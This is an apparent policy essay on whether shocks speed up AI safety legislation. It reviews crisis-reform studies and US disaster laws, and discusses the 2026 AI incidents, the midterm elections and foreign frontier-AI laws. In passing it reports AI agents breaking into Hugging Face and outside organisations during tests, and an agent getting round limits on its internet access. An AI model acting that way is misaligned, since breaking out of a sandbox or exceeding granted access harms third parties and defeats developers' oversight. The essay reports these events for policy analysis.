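| No directly elected president | 1.5 |
| Directly elected president | 3.4 |
| Executive's party lacks a majority in the legislature | 1.6 |
| Executive's party has a majority | 2.7 |
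| Most constrained executive | 1.4 |
| Least constrained executive | 3.7 |

Inflation followed a similar pattern. In countries where it had been at least 14.05%, it fell by an extra 3.7 points the next year if there was no directly elected president and by an extra 11.6 points if there was one. Governments also made larger deficit cuts early in their terms, and each additional year before the next election was associated with a further cut of about 0.2% of GDP. However, the extra benefit of a legislative majority in a crisis was clear only in the first year.

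The overall effect of a crisis is hard to separate from how the study defined one. Some deficits are high because of a temporary problem, such as a recession, and would fall the next year without reform. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that reverse causality is also a problem, since a country without a crisis has nothing to stabilise. The differences between strong and weak governments are more convincing, because a temporary problem should fade under both.

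These results have mixed implications for Congress, because the United States has a directly chosen executive but also many constraints on it and, from January 2027, a divided government. A crisis could still change votes in Congress, but the study gives no reason to expect it to respond as quickly as a government that can pass its own bills.

Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*, reached a very different conclusion. They studied banking, inflation and debt crises in 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. They measured reform with seven indices, each on a scale from 0 to 1, of how far a government had opened up parts of its economy, such as agriculture, trade or banking. They compared the five years from the start of a crisis with other periods, and found that countries heading for a crisis had mostly not been on a different path beforehand.

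None of the seven indices rose significantly after a crisis, and three fell. The banking index fell by 0.036, the index for current payments such as trade receipts by 0.040, and the capital-flow index by 0.050, which were falls of between 6% and 9% of each index's average value. The falls came mainly from autocracies, where the banking and capital-flow indices both fell by about 0.08. Gokmen and colleagues think autocrats who feared losing power protected established businesses.

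The study found no significant effect on any index in democracies, but that does not show that crises had no effect there. For capital flows, the estimate was a fall of 0.028, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.06 to a tiny rise. The comparison is also imperfect because 56% of the observations fell within five years of a crisis, which left relatively few normal years to compare them with.

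### Political crises and polarisation

Campos and Nugent, in *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?*, suggest that a crisis brings reform when it breaks up political coalitions. With Cheng Hsiao, they studied trade and labour-market reform in about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. Economic crises either had little effect on these reforms or held them back. Political crises often helped trade reform but often hindered labour reform. Their summary does not include the size of these effects.

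The effect of a crisis may also depend on who is in office. In *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, Fidrmuc and Mayes measured reform by five-year changes in an index of economic freedom, mainly in OECD and eastern European countries. They found little evidence that crises in general lead to reform. Right-wing governments freed up the economy more after high inflation but not after recessions. They think this is because inflation threatened those governments' own supporters, which fits the idea that a crisis's effect on reform depends on whom it hurts.

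Fidrmuc and Mayes also looked for reforms by politicians whose parties usually oppose them, and found that these were the exception. In theory, voters should trust such politicians more, because they are less likely to be using the crisis as an excuse. New Zealand's Labour finance minister Roger Douglas, for example, met less resistance to deregulation in the 1980s than Margaret Thatcher did in Britain. By this reasoning, a Republican such as Obernolte might be a more persuasive sponsor of AI duties after an accident than a Democrat.

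A crisis can also make agreement harder by dividing people. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi argued in *Resolving Debt Overhang* (2014) that countries become more polarised and their politics more fragmented after financial crises, which leads to legislative stalemate. Debtors and creditors, for instance, want opposite remedies for the same crash. According to Gokmen and colleagues, the study found roughly no effect of crises on financial reform, but most of its estimates were imprecise.

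Even a shock that pushes everyone in the same direction may not unite them. Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, simulated 100 people with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people moved towards those they roughly agreed with and away from those they didn't. After about 14 simulated years, when small extreme groups had formed on each side of a moderate majority, a shock moved everyone to the right.

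A shift of up to 0.15 made no lasting difference, and the population still split between the two extremes. A shift of between 0.2 and 0.7 left about 20 people at one extreme and 80 at the other. Only a shift of at least 0.75, three-quarters of the scale, produced agreement. A milder shock could reduce polarisation if it came before the extreme groups had formed. The simulation models the public and does not use real opinion data, so it cannot predict how senators would react to an AI accident, but it gives a reason to doubt that shared alarm is enough once the camps are established.

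### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as reform. Alesina and colleagues looked at deficits and inflation, which also defined their crises. A government with a very high deficit has an obvious reason to cut it. Gokmen and colleagues asked whether debt, banking or inflation crises led governments to liberalize areas as different as agriculture and electricity. A bank failure doesn't make cheaper electricity or freer farm prices more urgent.

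Gokmen and colleagues, like Fidrmuc and Mayes, mostly counted moves towards freer markets as reform. A government that responded to a crash with tighter limits on foreign lending would have lowered its score, even if its voters considered the limits a reform. An AI safety law would add duties for companies, so evidence that crises slow deregulation is of little use in predicting whether an accident would help to pass such a law.

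Crises also differ in size, so an average over all of them could hide a strong response to the worst ones. Campos and Nugent cite a study by Drazen and Easterly of more than 150 countries, in which extremely high inflation preceded reform but large budget deficits and shrinking economies did not. Alesina and colleagues, however, found that governments cut very large deficits sharply, especially those above 10.6% of GDP.

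A serious AI accident would resemble the deficits in that a safety law would address the harm directly. But a government with a high deficit knows which figure to bring down, whereas after an accident it would still have to work out which rule would have prevented it. Histories of safety laws are more useful on this point, though they describe individual cases and can't be used to estimate an average effect.

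### Safety laws that followed disasters

In three well-known American cases, Congress already had a bill before the disaster:

| Disaster | Earlier bill | When the public learned of it | Law signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine | Introduced in June 1933 | October 1937 | 25 June 1938 |
| Thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects | Introduced in April 1961 | 15 July 1962, for its near approval in the US | 10 October 1962 |
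| Exxon Valdez oil spill | Versions since the 1970s | 24 March 1989 | 18 August 1990 |

The drug bill of 1933 had been stuck for more than four years when a Tennessee company sold an untested medicine that killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Existing law did not require safety tests. One obstacle to the bill had been a dispute over which agency should police drug advertising. Congress settled it in March 1938 by giving the job to the Federal Trade Commission, and passed the main law three months later. After the deaths, it also added a requirement that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. The disaster strengthened the bill and helped end the delay, but legislators still had to resolve the dispute over advertising.

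In 1962 the law matched the disaster less closely. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill would have limited drug patents. By that summer a Senate committee had weakened it. Then *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market while the drug was harming thousands of babies abroad. President Kennedy signed a law 87 days later.

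The law strengthened safety reviews and made companies prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was danger, not ineffectiveness. This fits Kingdon's account, in which advocates attach their existing proposals to whatever problem gets attention. It also shows that a near miss can be enough to get a law passed, at least when the harm elsewhere is easy to see. Despite the publicity, Congress left out the patent limits, which Kefauver had wanted most and which would have cost the industry most.

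The Exxon Valdez oil spill is the closest parallel to the dispute over AI. For well over a decade, Congress had failed to agree on a national law about who pays for oil spills, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override stricter state laws. After the tanker ran aground in Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states impose further liability. Supporters of preemption lost that dispute, as they would if Congress chose floor preemption for AI, which sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. Even with a visible disaster and years of earlier drafts, the law took almost 17 months to enact.

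In all three cases the earlier bill probably saved time, because legislators had already done much of the drafting and knew what they disagreed about. The cases cannot show what would have happened without that bill. Legislators also tend to draft bills on problems that already worry them, so that worry could explain both the earlier bill and the later law.

### Disasters that did not produce laws

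Anyone who studies only disasters that led to laws will overestimate how often disasters produce them. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, a bipartisan proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. It failed despite a finished text, organised supporters and a recent tragedy.

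Data security is a closer comparison to AI than oil spills are. In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach that exposed the personal details of more than 140 million Americans. Members of Congress had been proposing national rules on data breaches for over a decade, and one of the main disputes was whether those rules should override state laws. The oil spill had helped to end a similar dispute over preemption, but this one continued after the Equifax breach. In 2018 Congress gave people the right to freeze their credit files for free, but the breach did not lead to a national standard for reporting such incidents.

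Suppose 40 disasters happen when a bill is already drafted, and ten of them, or 25%, lead to a law within two years. Someone who looks only at those ten will see a draft every time and may wrongly conclude that a disaster plus a draft is enough. To find out whether the draft helped, the analyst also needs disasters without one. If two out of 20 of those led to a law, or 10%, then laws followed disasters two and a half times as often when a draft existed.

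Even this comparison leaves out laws that passed without a disaster. If Congress passed a drafted safety bill within two years 20% of the time without a disaster, the disasters raised the chance by only five percentage points. An analyst who wants to know what an AI accident would change should therefore estimate, before any accident, how likely the bill is to pass anyway.

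## What the AI incidents and elections of 2026 changed

The events of 2026 are a test of the claim that shocks speed up legislation. Frontier models caused several serious incidents that summer, and in November voters replaced the majorities in both chambers of Congress. By early December, Congress had still not enacted a frontier safety law. Separating the responses that the shocks set off from those already under way helps show what the shocks contributed.

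### Incidents and responses

In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

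OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After an agent in training got round limits on its internet access in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

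| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
| 23 July | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Bill based on a June draft |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches | Incident |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Voluntary step |
| Early September | Senator Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI | New response |
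| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | Request for a law |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a broader pause | Voluntary step |
| 29 September | Six company heads sign an accord at the White House | Possible substitute for a law |
| November | House members launch an AI safety caucus | New body with no power to pass laws |

The FRONTIER Act came within days of the attack, but most of its duties came from the draft of 4 June. The emergency power to stop a model was new. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The sponsors introduced the bill three days later with detailed rules on hearings, deadlines and court review, so they had probably drafted the power earlier. The attack may still have affected the bill's timing and how much attention it got.

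In the Senate talks, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were building on an AI bill they had got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). They were considering whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill to create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally.

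All this fits Kingdon's account, in which advocates attach proposals they already have to a new problem. Hawley's investigation was a more direct response to the attack, and it could produce facts that help lawmakers write a law. According to Lau and colleagues, the House caucus plans to assess the causes of future AI failures, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Neither the investigation nor the caucus can impose duties on developers.

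### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This went further than a promise to behave well. It matters just as much that the rules would be national, because in 2025 the company had told the government that state rules could weaken national security.

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also the company most supportive of the Senate talks. The draft in those talks combined federal duties with an override of state AI laws. OpenAI's support suggests that it would accept real federal duties in exchange for the override, but leaves open whether it would accept the same duties if California could add to them.

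The company also had a reason to look responsible, because its own agents had carried out the attack. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, doubted that the industry's leaders wanted much regulation. He summed up their message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The company's endorsement of a published bill would be better evidence of what it wanted than its appeal or Penniman's suspicion, but the Senate negotiators had not published a bill.

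### The accord of 29 September

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The outside audits resemble those the House bills would require, but the accord carries no penalties.

In the war-of-attrition model, an agreement like this can delay a law by making the status quo easier to live with. The timing gives that idea little support. Early on 29 September, before news of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill, so the signing cannot have stopped them. However, senators may have expected such an agreement, because Speaker Mike Johnson had said two weeks earlier that he and Trump were summoning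 AI leaders to the White House.

Johnson had already said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." The accord gave a legislator who already thought so a convenient argument, but it was probably not the reason for his position. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, still said in December that Congress had an obligation to legislate. The accord would matter most to senators between these two positions. If one of them had supported a safety bill in the summer and then cited the accord as a reason to drop it, that would be good evidence of substitution.

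### Why the Senate talks stopped before the vote

The Senate talks on an AI safety bill stalled in under three weeks. On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), she described new disagreements over how far it should go. By 29 September, Ted Cruz was saying that any committee markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

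Simsek and Yildiz's work on bargaining before elections suggests that if both parties are optimistic about the vote, each may hold out for the better terms it expects afterwards.

In the earlier example, the winner of the election gets 80% of the gain from a law. Winning Congress is probably worth less than that on AI, because most bills still need 60 Senate votes and the president can veto them. Suppose the winner gets 55% and the loser 45%, and each party gives itself a 60% chance of winning. Each then expects 51% of the gain, or 102% together. If waiting for the election reduced the gain by 5%, they would do better to settle now. But in mid-September the election was seven weeks away. If waiting until then reduced the gain by 1%, they would still expect about 101% between them, and no deal could satisfy both.

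This explanation works only if both parties are optimistic about their own chances. If they had agreed that Democrats had an 80% chance of winning, Democrats would have expected a 53% share and Republicans 47%. They could have settled on that division in September and avoided the losses from waiting.

The negotiators' statements fit the model only partly. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he wanted to move forward and was frustrated by the delay, which he blamed on a lack of bipartisan agreement on the bill. A chairman who expected to lose his committee in January would want an early deal, so Cruz may not have shared the optimism that the model requires. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to a tight schedule and other priorities. Negotiators waiting for a better result would seldom say so, but ordinary disagreement and lack of time can explain most of what happened.

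Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the main House bill, did not seem to be waiting either. On 15 September she promoted the bill at a public event, though she said it should "just be the start", according to Roll Call.

The weeks after the election are a better test. Once both parties knew who would control Congress, optimism about the vote could no longer keep them from agreeing. If that optimism had been the only obstacle, the Senate negotiators should have settled fairly quickly on terms closer to what Democrats wanted. A month later they had published no text. A month is short for a complicated bill, but the lack of a text makes it less likely that the election was the main obstacle.

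### The new seat counts

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By 3 December they had 260 of the 435 House seats, their highest total since 1993, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. They won the last of these by just over 300 votes after a recount in Minnesota. Two Louisiana seats were still to be decided in runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans were favoured in both.

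The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that Democrats rose from 47 Senate seats to 56, their largest gain since 1958. They are still four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. On 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare, which at least shows the threat was not absolute.

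### What voters said about AI

Polls gave very different pictures of how much AI mattered in the election, mainly because they asked different questions.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Importance of data centres in the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", another 33% "major" |
| NBC poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
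| Cygnal, after the election | What drove respondents' votes | 1% chose AI, the lowest of all options |

The exit-poll figures come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and the October figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Mills reports the result from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

These results can all be correct. Suppose 100 voters rate five issues separately and 60 of them call every issue a major factor, so each issue scores 60%. If the same voters have to pick one issue, the five scores add up to 100%, and an issue that nobody picks scores 0%. The exit poll therefore shows that many voters cared about data centres to some degree, while the other two show that few considered them the most important issue.

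Even the subject of the exit poll is uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says voters were rating "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes a similar result for "AI data centers". CBS and NBC have long shared an exit poll, so NBC probably used similar wording. If so, the 56% who gave one of the top two answers were rating buildings, and the result is very little evidence of their views on outside audits or rules for dangerous models.

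Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests, according to Mills, with voters approving 27 restrictions and rejecting 13 proposals that favoured construction. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. Yet Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than other Democrats, Reason notes. Reason attributes this to Republican candidates also turning against data centres, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out.

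There is better evidence that voters would welcome rules for the industry. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A legislator can reasonably conclude that regulating AI would be popular, but probably not that he would lose his seat for voting against the FRONTIER Act.

### What had moved by early December

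AI had risen on the agenda. In mid-September, several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, even though industry leaders had just issued dire warnings. After the election, according to WFTV, Chuck Schumer's spokeswoman said that Senate Democrats would make AI a top priority and were working on comprehensive legislation. John Hickenlooper called the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election and named AI safety as one of three tests.

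Proposals also multiplied, and some went much further than audits. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

The proposed terms also changed. In Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act, the wider incident reporting and the rules for AI that helps build new AI address concerns that the summer's incidents raised. Her switch to floor preemption has no obvious connection to the incidents and probably owes more to her party's victory.

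The dispute over preemption was still unresolved on 4 December, when the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for overlap with the White House's March framework. That might help to get Trump's signature. But the framework's goals include child protection, electricity prices and intellectual property, so a bill could match them closely and still contain no rules against catastrophic risk.

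### Why one year cannot settle the question

Nobody can know what would have happened in 2026 without the Hugging Face attack. The June draft shows that Congress was already moving towards a safety bill, and more capable models, new state laws and the approaching election would have kept up the pressure anyway. Industry leaders' warnings in September are hard to treat as a separate cause, because the incidents may have prompted some of them.

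The lack of a law is also only weak evidence that the shocks had no effect. Suppose Congress has a 5% chance of passing a frontier law in any five months without a shock, and that a shock either triples this chance or doesn't change it. Someone who thought in July that these two possibilities were equally likely would put the chance that shocks help at 47% after five months without a law, or at 75% if a law had passed. Her view should therefore change little until Congress passes a law or more time goes by without one.

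By 4 December, 141 days had passed since Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That is longer than the 87 days between the thalidomide story and the 1962 drug law, but much shorter than the 17 months between the Exxon Valdez spill and the law that followed.

A second shock that autumn, a security scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia, offers a rough comparison. The scandal broke on 29 October, and within 18 days the Commerce Department had issued a rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. By 1 December House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and members were circulating revised text from several existing bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Chip controls moved faster after this shock than frontier safety rules did after the other. But chip controls could be added to a bill that Congress passes every year, and many members already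 saw the chips as a threat to national security, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the shocks themselves.

### Published forecasts

Several people with a close view of Congress made predictions in the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Prediction | Result by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Gold | Senators might introduce a safety bill as early as the next week | They did not |
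| 15 September | Barrasso | No AI proposal would be ready for a vote in that session | Correct |
| 16 September | John Kennedy, Republican senator from Louisiana | A bill was impossible before the election and probably in the lame duck | Correct so far |
| 18 November | Crowell & Moring | Bipartisan openings, but scope and timing uncertain | Still open |
| 4 December | Nat Purser, an advocate of mandatory audits | "Real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress | Still open |

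*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) is the source of Kennedy's prediction. He made an exception for his own bill, which would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. He planned to seek the Senate's unanimous consent for it. Purser thought public concern and new state laws had improved the chances of federal rules since 2025. Crowell & Moring were more cautious because different parties would control Congress and the White House.

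None of these forecasts included a probability, so they are hard to score. The pessimists did better in the autumn, but short-term pessimism about Congress is usually right. Someone who knew nothing about the bills could have predicted at the start of every quarter since 2023 that no federal frontier safety law would pass in the next three months, and been right each time.

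## What legislatures that acted did differently

By December 2026, while Congress debated, the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that put safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. The United Kingdom and Canada had not. If Congress is slow because too many people can block a bill, legislatures where fewer people can block one should have moved faster.

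| Case | Introduced | Enacted | Months | Who had to agree | Party control | Main shock | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 | Parliament, Council | Many parties | ChatGPT | Strong |
| EU, 2026 amendments | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 | Parliament, Council | Many parties | None, but a fixed deadline | Little change |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Mid-2024 | January 2025 | About 8 | Assembly, president | Divided | None specific to AI | Light |
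| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9 | Two chambers, governor | Democratic | None | Light |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 | Two chambers, governor | Democratic | None | Light to moderate |
| UK, promised bill | Never | No | Over 26 since the promise | Government | Labour majority | None | None |
| Canada, AIDA | June 2022 | Lapsed January 2025 | 31 | Government, one other party | Liberal minority | ChatGPT | None |
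| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | No | 4 so far | Two chambers, president | Republican | Hugging Face attack | None |

The counts leave out earlier bills that failed. California took 20 months from its first attempt, and South Korea took more than four years from its first AI bill in 2020.

### How ChatGPT changed the EU's law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set testing and record-keeping duties for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models have no single use, so the draft barely covered them.

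The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote, both had to accept the text of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council adopted its position, which left most of the rules on general-purpose AI for the Commission to write afterwards. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and added duties for developers of the models behind products like ChatGPT.

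Opposition to those duties could have stopped the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. Four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. These three had about 47%, so they needed only one more government.

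Negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the law firm Cooley notes.

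ChatGPT led EU legislators to widen the AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act at first covered only systems with a specific purpose, and that legislators added the section on models after ChatGPT's release.

It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT also delayed the law. The AI Act took 38 months. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, took 22, and the EU's data protection regulation took 51. The AI Act was already slow when ChatGPT arrived, because the Parliament still had more than 3,000 proposed amendments to work through. Once the Parliament had a position, the Digital Services Act took nine more months and the AI Act took twelve. The dispute over models may therefore have added about three months at the end, plus an unknown amount earlier. The Parliament also faced elections in June 2024,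 which gave negotiators a reason to finish. If the EU had quickly passed its original text, it would have needed a second law to cover the models behind ChatGPT.

The late addition left a gap that became important in 2026, because legislators kept a definition of "serious incident" that they had written for finished systems. It covers deaths, serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI's agents did no physical damage when they broke into Hugging Face, so on a literal reading the company may have had no duty to report the break-in. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. OpenAI reported the break-in to EU regulators. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the company did not report an incident in May, when its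 agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages.

### Eight months to postpone the rules

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Negotiators agreed on it on 7 May, and the Parliament's committees approved the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, Agence Europe reported. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records.

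Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028. The amendments also tightened some rules. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a new ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place.

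aicentral wrote that the Council reached its position on the postponement in weeks. It took about 16 weeks, compared with 85 for the original Act. The same two institutions had to agree both times, so the number of veto points cannot explain the difference. The amendments were shorter and asked less of companies, which must explain some of it. The default was also different. If talks on the original Act had failed, nothing would have happened to anyone. If talks on the amendments had failed, companies would have faced duties on a known date without the standards for meeting them.

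### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The Assembly vote was 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Democrats held both chambers and the governor's office but disagreed about the bill. In a letter quoted by the AI Now Institute, eight Democratic members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for the state's "innovation economy".

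Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on evidence. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

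The duties shrank twice on the way, first between the two bills and then while SB 53 was before the legislature:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | From 2030 | None |
| Size of developer that bears the main duties | Over $100 million to train a model | Over $100 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
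| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

For a model that took $1 billion of computation to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. The deadline for reporting most incidents went from 72 hours to 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Wiener also dropped a proposed state board to oversee frontier models.

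Some of the bill's critics changed their position. In 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates", and noted that many developers already did what the bill required (Anthropic, 2025). Meta called the law a "positive step" after Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Several business groups remained opposed.

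Accounts conflict on what the other large developers did. Industry Insider lists Meta and OpenAI among the most vocal opponents of SB 53, while Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* describes most companies as neutral. In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) asked California not to duplicate the EU code of practice, which the company was about to sign. The letter looks more like bargaining over terms than neutrality or outright opposition.

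The spatial model fits this outcome better than a war of attrition does. The obstacle was getting Newsom's signature, and Wiener changed the bill until Newsom would sign it. The outcome resembles a concession by Wiener, because he accepted a law largely on his opponents' terms. But the developers who opposed SB 1047 were content with no law, so waiting did not wear them down.

Newsom said he wanted more evidence, but that explains only part of the change. The expert group had stressed independent evaluation, yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists the removal of audits among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Newsom had also complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest developers, but he signed SB 53, which had a higher size threshold. The experts' report may have helped both men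 agree on a law, but bargaining probably decided how strict it was.

One of those changes made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. The Institute for Law & AI found that three of the law's four categories now require physical harm, so a developer often would not have to report an AI agent that escaped its test environment and attacked another company. After the Hugging Face attack, a state executive order required officials to recommend a wider definition of a reportable incident.

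### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. As passed, it would have banned the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. While Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it, veto it or negotiate changes, California enacted SB 53. MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in two large states might be harder for the federal government to override.

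Hochul signed in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring the bill closer to California's. They cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and adopted the $500 million revenue threshold, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar law, SB 315. Later states could save time by borrowing from California's law, and developers had less reason to fight duties they already had to meet there. The three laws are therefore more like one success that spread than three separate successes.

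### South Korea's law in a constitutional crisis

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024, despite a severe conflict with the president. Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly, where his opponents held the majority, had impeached him eleven days later.

The Act was easier to pass because it required little of companies. It combines 19 bills, and much of it supports the AI industry with research funding, data and training. Developers of the largest models have to assess and reduce risks and prepare for accidents, but the highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Its passage fits the spatial model's prediction that even a divided government should be able to pass a mild law when there are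 no existing rules. The prediction worked less well for the previous Assembly, whose AI bills lapsed when its term ended in 2024.

### Britain and Canada

In Britain, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and in July 2024 it won enough seats to pass almost any bill it wanted. More than two years later, ministers had not introduced a bill to set those rules. Nobody had blocked one, so what the government wanted must explain the delay.

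*The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back to stay in line with the Trump administration. That June it reported that they now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. A government consultation on copyright drew more than 11,500 responses, and aicentral reports that only 3% of online respondents supported the government's preferred option. Creative industries and AI companies both rejected that option, and the government dropped it. Tying safety rules to the copyright dispute probably made them harder to pass.

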